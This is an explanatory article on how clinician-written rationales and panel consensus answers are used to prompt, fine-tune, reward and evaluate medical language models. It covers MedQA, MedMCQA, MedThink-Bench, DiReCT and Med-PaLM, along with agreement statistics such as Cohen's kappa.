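# Clinician-written rationales and consensus answers as training data for medical AI

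## What a clinician's rationale is and how a model can learn from it

Large language models write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. They get most of their medical knowledge from the general web pages, books and articles in their training data. To improve answers to medical questions, developers often train models further on specialist text or include it in prompts. Some of that text comes from clinicians who answer a question and then write down how they reached the answer. A written explanation of why an answer is right is called a rationale.

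An exam question shows the parts. The one below shortens an item that Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, used in their prompts. A 42-year-old man has high blood pressure, a large mass on one adrenal gland and raised metanephrines (breakdown products of adrenaline-like hormones) in his urine. Surgeons will remove the gland in two weeks. Which drug should he start first: (A) labetalol, (B) potassium chloride, (C) nifedipine or (D) phenoxybenzamine? The answer is D, and a rationale for it could run in three steps:

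1. The mass, the blood pressure and the metanephrines point to a pheochromocytoma, a tumor that secretes adrenaline-like hormones.
2. These hormones tighten blood vessels by acting on alpha receptors, and surgery can release a dangerous surge of them.
3. The patient therefore needs an alpha-blocker before the operation. Phenoxybenzamine is one; labetalol blocks mainly beta receptors and can make the pressure rise.

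The sequence of steps from the facts of the case to the answer is a reasoning path, and this question has more than one. Another clinician might reach D by elimination, because the patient's potassium is normal, labetalol is risky, and nifedipine relaxes the vessels without blocking the receptors. If five clinicians answer the question and four choose D, a panel that decides by vote adopts D as its consensus answer. (Other panels talk until they agree, or leave the decision to one senior reader.) The consensus covers only the answer D. The four may have reached it by different paths, and the fifth clinician's objection is lost unless somebody writes it down.

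A developer can show the three steps to a model in a prompt, train the model to reproduce them, score the model's explanations against them, or use that score as a reward during training.

### Two collections of exam questions

Many experiments on these uses draw on two public datasets. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled MedQA from medical licensing exams and mock tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The US part holds 12,723 four-option questions, split into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. Many questions open with a long description of a patient. Jin and colleagues also supplied 18 textbooks, and two physicians judged that these held enough evidence to answer 88 of 100 sampled questions. The dataset has no explanations, so a person or a model has to write any rationales for it.

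*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) includes explanations. Its 193,155 questions cover 21 subjects and come from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests. *Medmarks* (2026), a recent suite of medical benchmarks, still includes them. The questions are short, averaging about 13 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes), compared with 117 in MedQA. The raw material came largely from open websites and books. Pal and colleagues removed duplicates and badly formatted items and ran a grammar checker over the text, but their quality checks did not have clinicians compare or agree on the explanations.

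Some of these explanations contain little reasoning. One question asks which ultrasound finding is most strongly linked to an abnormal number of chromosomes in the fetus. The explanation states that the correct answer, cystic hygroma, has the strongest link and adds related facts, but it gives no reason for the ranking. Singhal and colleagues chose not to judge models against the reference texts in MedMCQA and three similar datasets, partly because the sources were inconsistent and often included automated tools or people without clinical training.

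### Rationales in a prompt

The easiest way to use rationales leaves the model unchanged. A developer places a few worked questions, or exemplars, before the new question, each with a rationale between its question and answer. The model tends to continue in the same form, so it writes out intermediate steps before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the method its name. With eight exemplars, Google's PaLM model beat the best earlier result on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

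When Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer, accuracy fell to about the level of ordinary prompting. Explanations in exam books usually follow the answer, so a developer who uses them has to move them before it. The wording of the reasoning mattered much less than its position. Three people wrote separate chains of thought for the same exemplars, and every version beat ordinary prompting by a wide margin.

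Chain-of-thought exemplars did not improve accuracy on two sets of medical exam questions. Singhal and colleagues worked with clinicians on the exemplars for Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained to follow instructions. Accuracy on MedQA was 60.3%, the same as with plain question-and-answer exemplars, and accuracy on MedMCQA fell from 56.5% to 53.6%. One possible reason is that many MedMCQA questions ask for a single fact. Wei and colleagues had likewise found small or negative effects on math problems that take only one step.

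What rescued the method on MedQA was repetition. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the model write several reasoning paths for the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words, and took the majority answer. If path *i* out of *m* ends in the answer $a_i$, the final answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a),$$

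where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the path ends in *a* and 0 if it does not. If seven of eleven paths for the adrenal question end in D, three in A and one in C, the answer is D. The method rests on a hunch that sound paths, however varied, converge on one answer while mistakes scatter. With 40 paths per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. With 11 paths, Flan-PaLM rose from 60.3% to 67.6% on MedQA and from 56.5% to 57.6% on MedMCQA. It lost ground, from 79.0% to 75.2%, on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts.

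Taking a vote among eleven samples from one model only partly resembles polling a panel of clinicians. The samples share whatever errors the model has learned, so an error about labetalol could win the vote unanimously. Agreement among the samples is still informative. When Singhal and colleagues sampled 41 reasoning paths per question and withheld the 45% of answers with the weakest agreement, accuracy on the remaining MedQA questions reached 82.5%.

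### Rationales as a training target

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model. The developer supplies a question *x* and a target text *y*, here the rationale followed by the answer, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to make that exact text more probable. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, state the usual objective, which for a single example of *T* tokens is

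$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; \theta).$$

At each position, the model assigns a probability to the correct next token, given the question and all the target tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is near zero when the probability is close to one, and large when it is close to zero. Training lowers the sum of these values over all the target tokens.

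Suppose the three-step rationale has 80 tokens and the answer, "D", has one. Then 80 of the 81 terms in the loss come from the explanation, so the model is trained mostly to imitate wording. If it favors "constrict" where the clinician wrote "tighten", the loss goes up, even though the medical meaning is the same. The proportions are similar in MedMCQA, where explanations average 66 tokens and answers 2.7, so a model that trains on both gets about 96% of its loss terms from the explanations.

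The terms differ in size, though. If the model gives each explanation token a probability of 0.8 and the final "D" a probability of 0.9, the answer contributes about 0.6% of the total loss. If the model gives "D" only 0.1, the share is about 11%. Loss also varies within the rationale. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that, in fine-tuning on long chains of thought, the most frequent high-loss tokens were words that mark a turn in the argument, such as "Perhaps" and "Thus". Some of the 80 tokens also contain the medical reasoning. Once the model has written that the patient needs an alpha-blocker and that phenoxybenzamine is one, the letter D is nearly determined. A model can thus learn more than style from a rationale, but the objective gives medical tokens such as "alpha" no more weight than connectives such as "therefore".

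Two groups have tried to correct this. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) took a model's correct solutions, swapped individual tokens for the model's next-best choices and let it continue from there. If the new answer was wrong, they marked the original token as critical, and they trained on critical tokens alone. On MedQA this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 46.4% with standard fine-tuning to 49.8%. The gain was only 0.9 points when they used a lighter method that updates a small set of added parameters. Shi and colleagues kept the standard first stage and added a second one on the answer tokens only, which improved a combined score for accuracy and format on math, science and general reasoning tasks. Training on the answer alone from the start cut that score for Qwen2.5-7B from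 0.76 to 0.50, because the outputs lost their required structure. Neither group used rationales from clinicians, so the size of the effect on such text is unknown.

### Rationales as a reference and as a reward

Evaluators can also keep a rationale out of training and use it to grade a model's reasoning. They split the reference explanation into separate reasons and calculate the share that appear in the model's explanation, called reasoning recall. If the model identifies the tumor and picks the alpha-blocker but omits the surge during surgery, it has given two of the three reasons, so its recall is two thirds. A single reference explanation can undercount sound reasoning, because a model that reasoned by elimination could score one third or less with an argument that most clinicians would accept.

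The same comparison can drive reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several attempts at a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest score is whether the final answer is right. Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025) object in *MedCEG* that this can reinforce shortcuts, as when a model jumps to a diagnosis without weighing the pathology findings and happens to be correct. Multiple-choice exams make the problem worse, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Lucky answers are rarer in free-response arithmetic, where Wei and colleagues checked 50 chains of thought that had led to correct answers and found that only two had done so by coincidence.

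Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, built a reward from text by experts. The American College of Radiology convenes panels that rate whether a scan is appropriate for a given condition and publish a justification for each rating. Tziakouri and Menolascina took about 1,800 of these entries and had a language model condense the justifications into short claims, with people checking the output. Their reward for an attempt is

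$$R = \mathbf{1}(\text{answer correct}) \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} \cos(e_i, g_j),$$

where $e_i$ is a numerical representation of the *i*-th expert sentence, $g_j$ is one of the *j*-th sentence in the model's reasoning, and the cosine measures how alike they are. Applied to the adrenal question, an attempt that ends in D and whose best matches to the three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 earns 0.7. The same reasoning with the answer A earns nothing.

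The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 18% higher than a baseline on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives rare and common ratings equal weight. The experts' reasoning probably doesn't account for all of that gain, because the model also received summaries of the studies behind the guidelines and the baseline did not. This kind of similarity also depends partly on wording, so "give labetalol first" and "never give labetalol first" can count as similar even though they mean opposite things.

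Other medical projects use the same design with machine-written rationales. *Med-R³* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning that is close to a proprietary model's. Mu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write the explanations, turned them into graphs of linked findings, and rewarded a model for reproducing the essential links. Their 8-billion-parameter model answered 75.4% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with 73.1% after fine-tuning alone.

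### Cost, disagreement and trust

If a model can write the rationales, the first practical question is how much a clinician's time adds. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that large sets of good rationales are expensive to make, and *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs*, a 2025 review by Ma, Wang and colleagues, still counts the cost of expert annotation among the basic limits on fine-tuning. The sets can be very small, though. Five clinicians wrote the forty exemplar answers used for Med-PaLM. Clinician-written rationales are best compared with the machine-written rationales, or the answers without explanations, that the same hours or money would have produced.

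Experts also disagree, so a dataset needs a way to handle disagreement. One of Singhal and colleagues' exemplars is a question about the age at which routine screening mammography begins. Its explanation notes that the age varies by country, with 40 for the United States and closer to 50 for Europe, and chooses 40 for an American patient. A bare answer of "40" would have hidden this variation. Tziakouri and Menolascina dropped the cases on which the radiology panels had reached no consensus, which keeps disputed answers out of the reward but also removes the hardest questions. In HealthBench, physicians write the criteria for grading a model's answers, but they often disagree about how to apply them.

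A correct answer is weak evidence that the explanation a model has learned to give can be trusted. Another exemplar in Singhal and colleagues' MedQA prompt describes a grieving woman who checks her door lock five times before she leaves the house and counts out exactly five pieces of toilet paper. It asks which neurotransmitter her medication should target. The answer, serotonin, is correct, but the rationale mentions her sadness, appetite and sleep and leaves out the rituals, which are the findings that suggest obsessive-compulsive disorder. A model that imitated this text closely would learn a fluent explanation that omits the main clue. Separate tests are needed to determine whether learned explanations are sound, useful and faithful to what actually led the model to its answer.

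## How panels of clinicians write rationales and reach agreement: MedThink-Bench and DiReCT

Getting several clinicians to write down why they chose a drug, and combining their texts into one reference explanation, takes much longer than counting their votes, and projects differ at almost every stage of this work. MedThink-Bench (2025) and DiReCT (2024) are two resulting datasets of physician-written reasoning, both built chiefly to test models rather than train them.

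### From questions to written reasons

Many exam questions test a single remembered fact and leave little to explain, so dataset builders start by choosing which questions to use. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) built MedThink-Bench, described in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, from ten public datasets, including MedQA and MedMCQA. They removed duplicates and questions that depend on images, and medical experts then picked out the ones that need several steps of reasoning. Researchers who work from hospital records have to write their own questions. For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) worked with hematologists on 48 question templates about multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. These range from finding one entry in a patient's record to the hardest questions, which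 require a clinician to apply formal criteria to documents from several dates.

The panels are small, with ten experts working on MedThink-Bench and nine physicians on DiReCT. *ER-REASON*, a benchmark based on emergency-room records, includes 72 rationales by residents and practicing physicians. Checks on expertise vary. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, recruited medical adjudicators through Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and relied on the platform's certification of their expertise.

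Instructions largely determine what a rationale looks like. In *MedicalBench* (2026), annotators with medical training highlight the passages of a discharge summary that bear on a medical concept and add a short justification. The format in *ER-REASON* imitates how residents learn on the job. MedThink-Bench uses a list of separate steps, and DiReCT attaches a reason to each relevant finding in a patient's notes.

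The clinicians then work separately. In the myeloma study, two of four oncologists read each patient's chart without seeing each other's answers or any AI output. Machine-written drafts save time but weaken this independence. For *DDx-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 211 brain and spine imaging cases, GPT-5.2 drafted a structured version of each case, and physicians corrected it, finding faults in 137 of the drafts. Two physicians who start from the same draft can miss the same fault, and their agreement then partly reflects the draft.

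### Measuring agreement

The percentage of items on which two clinicians agree flatters them, since two people who guess will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Suppose two physicians sort 100 explanations into sound and unsound. Each calls half of them sound, and they agree on 80. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. This means the physicians reached 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

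In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that check medical reasoning step by step, two physicians judged whether each of 5,763 reasoning steps was faulty. They agreed on 84.71% of the steps, for a kappa of 0.691. This agreement may be somewhat inflated, because both physicians started from the same machine-made labels and changed them only where they saw a mistake.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is fairly high. Physicians in *DDx-TRACE* labeled scans as essential, optional or unnecessary to a diagnosis. They agreed 75.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.36. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 61% agreement, which happens when one label is much more common than the others.

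Agreement also falls as questions get harder. Among the myeloma specialists, kappa was 0.69 on simple lookups, 0.60 on questions about change over time, and 0.57 on the most complex questions. A high kappa doesn't show that the answers are correct, because two clinicians who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

### Settling disputes and dropping questions

Adjudication usually means that another expert settles the disagreement. *Beyond Majority Vote* notes that annotators may disagree because one of them missed information, entered the wrong label, or held a different view. The remedy differs in each case. Better instructions can reduce oversights but can't remove a real difference of medical opinion.

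In a study by Moll and colleagues, oncologists agreed directly on 65.2% of 500 questions. A senior hematologist reviewed the rest, settled the answers to another 28.6% of the 500, and excluded the remaining 6.2%. Of the adjudicated answers, 39.2% were equivalent or interchangeable, and another 36.4% differed in ways that made no clinical difference. Only 8.4%, about 12 questions, were clinically significant disagreements.

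Adjudicated answers can still be wrong. The team later reviewed 115 questions on which an AI system's answer differed from the reference, and the same hematologist who had settled the original disputes found that the system was right and the reference wrong on 11. The review would have missed any errors that the system and the reference shared, because it covered only questions on which they differed.

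Other projects assigned the roles differently. In *MedPRMBench*, a second physician checked and corrected the first one's work, and no third physician settled disagreements. *MedicalBench* kept a labeled example only if both annotators agreed on it after a review of the mismatches.

Rejecting disputed questions changes what a dataset contains. Moll and colleagues dropped none of their 200 lookup questions, but they dropped 21 of the 200 middle-level questions and 10 of the 100 hardest. For *DDx-TRACE*, senior physicians could not resolve 20 of the 211 cases. The researchers left these out of their experiments but kept them in the public release.

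### What a vote gains

The case for paying several clinicians rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose three of them answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability *p* = 0.8. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

The vote cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, and a panel of five would cut it to 5.8%. The Marquis de Condorcet made the general argument in 1785. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most clinicians get wrong. If each clinician is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

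Two annotators, with a third who decides when they disagree, reach the same 89.6% accuracy for less money, because the third is needed on only 32% of the questions. A third clinician who reads the earlier answers first may lean toward one of them, and the 89.6% figure would then no longer hold. Dropping every disputed question instead would leave 68% of the set, with 94.1% of the remaining answers correct.

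All of this assumes that the clinicians err independently, but people who trained on the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines share some of their errors. Suppose all three have learned an outdated rule that gives the same wrong answer on 10% of questions. To be right 80% of the time overall, each must be right on 88.9% of the others. The majority is then right on 86.9% of all questions, compared with 89.6% if their errors were independent, and adding more clinicians with the same training cannot raise this above 90%. The panel also agrees more often, because it is unanimous whenever the outdated rule applies, so those questions are not sent to the adjudicator.

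### Why reasoning paths are hard to merge

Clinicians can vote on answers because two who choose D have given the same answer. Explanations almost never match word for word, so someone must decide which sentences express the same step before a vote. In the adrenal question, the direct argument and the argument by elimination share little beyond the warning about labetalol, and that warning alone doesn't lead to phenoxybenzamine. Keeping every step from both would produce an explanation that neither clinician would have written. A model that gave one complete argument might then get credit for little more than half of the steps.

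Voting on each step separately can produce a contradiction, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose a diagnosis of hospital-acquired pneumonia requires both a new shadow on the chest X-ray and an onset after admission. One physician accepts both and makes the diagnosis. Another accepts only the shadow and a third accepts only the timing, so both reject it. The panel has then accepted each step by two votes to one but rejected the diagnosis that follows from them by the same margin.

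*DDx-TRACE* offers some evidence of how much physicians differ in the order they would request scans, even when they already know the diagnosis. Its cases came with published diagnoses, and at least two physicians separately put the scans in their preferred order. They agreed on 74.1% of the pairwise orderings. Of the 211 cases, 182 needed adjudication, though some disputes were about how hard or rare a case was. Most differences in order were small, such as two neighboring scans being swapped. The researchers therefore allowed ties, so a model can request tied scans in either order without losing points. It is harder to allow for such differences in prose rationales, because they can differ in content as well as in order.

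A dataset that keeps only one reasoning path per question gives a model only one way to reach each answer. In testing, a model can lose credit for a sound alternative even when the reference contains only an answer. On 39 of the 115 questions where Moll and colleagues' system differed from the reference, the hematologist judged that the patient's record supported either response.

### MedThink-Bench: explanations as lists of steps

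MedThink-Bench has 500 questions in ten fields, including pathology, pharmacology, prognosis, public health, and policy and ethics. Two physicians annotated each question independently. If they disagreed, a third examined the case and made the final annotation. Zhou and colleagues reported the agreement between annotators in a supplement. The finished dataset has one list of steps per question.

The preprint by Zhou and colleagues gives an example. A 62-year-old man has been in the hospital for a week after a stroke when he develops a fever and a cough that brings up pus. Which microorganism is the most likely cause? The answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*, and the experts' explanation has three steps:

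1. The white cell count and the temperature of 38.4°C suggest a bacterial infection.
2. Fever, cough and a new shadow on the chest X-ray a week after admission point to hospital-acquired pneumonia.
3. *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause of early-onset cases in patients who are not on a ventilator.

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model covered the first two steps and then chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, so it scored two thirds. Even this short list has a weakness. The model called the man's white cell count of 8,900 per cubic millimeter slightly elevated and still received credit for the step, although that count is normal for an adult.

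The score is a form of reasoning recall, with a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. The judge takes one expert step at a time and decides whether the whole explanation supports it, so differences in order or length don't matter. To test this scoring, Zhou and colleagues had medical experts rate explanations from twelve models, then compared those ratings with the judge's scores, the scores of a judge given no expert steps, and older measures of text similarity. In the table below, a Pearson correlation near 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together. Kendall's tau compares the order in which two methods rank the twelve models, and 1 means an identical order.

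| Scoring method | Pearson correlation with experts | Kendall's tau with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Judge without expert steps | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Text similarity | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

The judge without the steps scored every model far too high, between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ran from 0.45 to 0.76. Even with the steps, three small Llama models scored Llama-3.3-70B's explanations too high, between 0.70 and 0.89, compared with 0.52 to 0.55 from larger judges. Scoring with GPT-4o-mini took about 52 minutes and cost 80 cents, while the experts needed about 62 hours.

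The judge model may match the experts closely partly because both used the same list of steps. Zhou and colleagues say in one passage that the experts decide for themselves how many steps a question requires, and in another that they look for the steps already on the list. The preprint also credits the same ten people with the annotation and the human evaluation. The experiment is good evidence that a cheap model can apply the experts' steps much as the experts do, but weaker evidence that the steps cover every sound way to answer.

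Models with high reasoning scores did not always answer accurately. Google's MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score, 0.769, but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69.2%, but a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can give a wrong answer after partly valid reasoning, or reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Response length may also affect the scores, because recall does not penalize false or unnecessary statements, which favors models that write more.

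As for training, the preprint concedes that expert annotation was too expensive to make the dataset large enough to be of much use.

### DiReCT: reasons tied to a guideline

In *DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), published guidelines largely determine the diagnostic path before anyone annotates a note. Specialists turned the guidelines into a chart for each of 25 disease categories. The heart failure chart begins with suspected heart failure, based on risk factors, symptoms and signs such as swollen ankles. A raised level of a heart hormone in the blood makes the suspicion strong, and an abnormal heart ultrasound confirms the diagnosis. The share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat then determines the subtype.

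The researchers applied these charts to 511 notes from MIMIC-IV, a large database of de-identified hospital records, after deleting any text that gave away the final diagnosis. For each annotation, a physician highlighted an observation in the note, linked it to a diagnosis on the chart and wrote a rationale explaining why it supports that diagnosis. For the swollen ankles, the rationale might be that fluid collects in the legs when the heart pumps poorly. Each note has 8.5 observations on average.

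Nine physicians did this work, and three senior experts checked it for accuracy and completeness. This review can catch errors, but it can't show how often two physicians working separately would pick the same observations or give the same reasons. The shared charts probably make the annotations more consistent, but they also exclude sound reasoning that doesn't follow them.

Some notes lacked the evidence that the chart required, so the physicians added one plausible finding to each of 73 notes, such as a sputum culture that grew bacteria. Wang, Chang and Qian (2025) acknowledge on the project's data page, *MIMIC-IV-Ext-DiReCT*, that this makes the notes less faithful to the originals. The additions raised the accuracy of GPT-4 turbo, one of the leading models at the time, from 32.8% to 54.7% on these notes when it had the chart's sequence of diagnoses but not the criteria.

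Wang and colleagues scored a model on its diagnosis and its explanation. To score the explanation, they counted the observations that both the physician and the model picked out and for which the model also gave a matching reason and diagnosis. They then divided that count by the total number of observations that either one picked out. The table shows the results for GPT-4 turbo on the full set.

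| What the model received | Correct diagnosis | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | 63.6% | 0.074 |
| Sequence of diagnoses | 61.0% | 0.210 |
| Sequence and criteria | 61.1% | 0.273 |

The prompts differed between the first row and the others, so the comparison is rough, but accuracy barely moved while the explanation score more than tripled. Part of the low score comes from real mistakes. For example, in a note about a stroke caused by bleeding, GPT-4 turbo treated a brief loss of vision as evidence of a clot and gave too little weight to the blood in the patient's brain. Part may also come from sensible observations that the physician had not marked.

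A small language model, Llama 3 8B, did the matching. Wang and colleagues compared its judgments with the majority view of three physicians on 100 samples. The two agreed about 89% of the time for observations and 84% for reasons, so individual scores can be wrong. Wang and colleagues say the dataset is intended only for evaluating models.

### Adjusting models toward a panel's answers

Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, not only tested models but also tried to bring their answers closer to a panel's. They wrote 44 hypothetical cases about patient autonomy, patients' right to decide about their own care. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack refuses treatment, and the question is whether the ambulance crew should take him to the hospital anyway. Five physicians from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology answered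 yes or no to each case, and the majority answer became the consensus. Their agreement was 0.77 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial.

The researchers changed the prompts and left the models themselves alone. They added worked examples and hints, asked for step-by-step reasoning and reworded questions, and they stopped when they could no longer reduce the number of answers that differed from the consensus. Agreement rose sharply for all three models, as measured by Cohen's kappa:

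| Model | Matches before, of 44 | Matches after, of 44 | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 27 | 39 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 38 | 0 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 26 | 40 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

Gemini at first matched the panel on half the cases, which was no better than chance. Kappa shows this because, unlike a simple percentage, it corrects for chance agreement. Before the adjustment, the three models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.73, almost as closely as the physicians did, but they agreed far less with the panel. A vote among the models would therefore have kept many of the errors they shared.

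The gains are hard to generalize because Mugu and colleagues tuned the prompts and measured the improvement on the same 44 cases. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl with a broken elbow to the emergency department, and the question is whether the surgeon can go ahead with a non-urgent operation. Gemini first answered yes. The researchers then had ChatGPT reword the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini answered no because the girl's parents had not consented. The new wording pointed directly to the issue Gemini had missed. On an unfamiliar case, someone would have to spot the issue before they could write such a prompt.

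## Med-PaLM: forty exemplar answers written by five clinicians

In late 2022, Google's Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% of MedQA questions correctly, more than 17 percentage points above the best earlier model. It did much worse on the questions people ask about their own health. Clinicians judged that only 61.9% of a sample of these answers agreed with scientific consensus. Singhal and colleagues tried to improve the answers with a very small amount of text written by clinicians, and called the resulting model Med-PaLM.

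The clinicians' task was to write good answers for the general public. Such answers often include reasons but need not show how the writer reached the conclusion, so they are further from rationales than the lists of steps in MedThink-Bench are.

### Writing answers and discarding some

The researchers drew questions at random from three collections. They had built one of these, HealthSearchQA, from common search-engine queries about diseases and symptoms, such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?" LiveQA holds questions that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and MedicationQA holds questions about drugs. Five clinicians in the US and the UK, with experience in primary care, surgery, internal medicine and pediatrics, wrote the answers. The clinicians then discarded the question-and-answer pairs they considered poor examples for a model, which left forty.

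The figure of forty exemplar answers comes from the preprint of December 2022. In the *Nature* version of July 2023, Singhal and colleagues give 65. The training settings are identical in the two versions and the results barely differ, so both numbers presumably describe the same model, and one is either wrong or counts something different. *Publisher Correction* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), published that August, fixed only the numbering of the references.

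The clinicians usually discarded a pair because they felt they couldn't write an "ideal" answer, for example when the answer isn't known. This is a sensible precaution, because training repeats every exemplar, and any faults in it, many times. But suppose someone asks whether a certain supplement slows memory loss, and the few trials disagree. A careful doctor would explain that the evidence is thin, describe what the trials found and mention any risks. A clinician who thinks an ideal answer must be definite would drop the question, and the model would lose an example of how to say that something is unknown.

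The same filter probably removed some questions on which clinicians disagree. Singhal and colleagues don't describe any vote or adjudication among the five clinicians or report how many pairs were dropped. The myeloma study by Moll and colleagues, by contrast, shows that its exclusions fell mostly on the harder questions.

The gap matters because models of that time were poor at expressing doubt. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study presenting Med-PaLM*, the computer scientist Anthony Cohn said that a human doctor is likely to know when to seek a second opinion, and that language models could not yet do this. Singhal and colleagues also list communicating uncertainty among the abilities that still needed research.

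### Instruction prompt tuning

The team adapted an existing method called prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and uses training to find a better prompt. Retraining all 540 billion parameters of Flan-PaLM would have been expensive and would normally have required far more text than five clinicians could write.

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and does all its further work on these lists. In PaLM each list has 18,432 numbers. A written prompt can supply only the lists that belong to real tokens. A soft prompt is a series of lists that need not match any token, so training can set their numbers to whatever makes the desired answers more likely. Training went as follows:

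1. The researchers froze Flan-PaLM, so that none of its parameters could change.
2. They created a soft prompt with 100 positions and filled it with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. This gave 100 × 18,432 = 1,843,200 trainable numbers, about one for every 293,000 parameters in the model.
3. They placed the soft prompt before an ordinary written prompt, which contained instructions, worked examples or both, followed by the question. All three collections shared the soft prompt, while the written part varied.
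4. The model calculated how probable each token of the clinician's answer was, given everything before it.
5. Backpropagation, which works backward from the output to find how each number affects the error, passed through the frozen layers. The training program then adjusted the soft prompt alone.

If *S* is the soft prompt, *h* the written prompt, *x* the question and *y* the clinician's answer of *T* tokens, the loss is

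$$L(S) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid S, h, x, y_{<t}; \theta).$$

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, but here training changes *S* and leaves the model's parameters θ fixed. In the simplest form of this training, each step replaces *S* with $S - \eta\, \partial L / \partial S$, where the learning rate η scales the change. Singhal and colleagues used a common refinement of this rule, called AdamW, and chose a learning rate of 0.003 after trying three values. They called their version instruction prompt tuning because the soft prompt comes before a full written prompt rather than replacing it.

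One of the written prompts shows the kind of answer the team wanted. Its instructions call for "useful, complete and scientifically-grounded answers to patient queries", and it includes the question "What do I eat to reduce moles?" The two-sentence sample answer is that diet doesn't cause moles and changing it won't reduce them, and that most moles are harmless but a doctor should check one that changes.

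Training ran for 200 steps of 32 examples each, or 6,400 draws in total. With forty exemplars, each one was used about 160 times, or about 98 times with 65. The soft prompt is tiny compared with the model, but it still has about 46,000 adjustable numbers for each of the forty exemplars. It could therefore fit quirks of those particular answers, so the team needed a way to choose among the checkpoints, the versions saved during training.

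Developers often choose a checkpoint by measuring the loss on held-out examples. Singhal and colleagues doubted that this would work for health questions, which have many good answers, because a model can write a good answer while assigning a low probability to the clinician's. They instead asked a clinician to rank the responses to several held-out questions and kept the checkpoint that did best. Med-PaLM therefore reflects this clinician's preferences as well as the exemplars, and some of its later advantage over Flan-PaLM may come from this selection.

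### What clinicians thought of the answers

The team held focus groups and interviews with clinicians in the UK, the US and India to decide what raters should look for. Three clinicians then tried out the questions on 25 answers from each collection, and the researchers revised the instructions until the three gave similar ratings. Six of the twelve questions on the finished form cover agreement with scientific consensus, the extent of harm, the likelihood of harm, missing content, inappropriate content, and statements that don't apply to some groups of patients. The other six ask about comprehension, recall and reasoning, with separate questions for signs that each was correct or incorrect, because a long answer can contain both.

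The evaluation used 140 new questions, 100 from HealthSearchQA and 20 from each of the other collections. Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians each answered all of them. Nine other clinicians rated the answers without knowing their source, and each answer had one rater. Five people in India without medical training judged how helpful the answers were. The table gives the percentages from the *Nature* version and its supplement. Some figures in the preprint differ slightly, such as 15.1% instead of 15.3% for Med-PaLM's omissions.

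| Judgment | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Shows correct recall of knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
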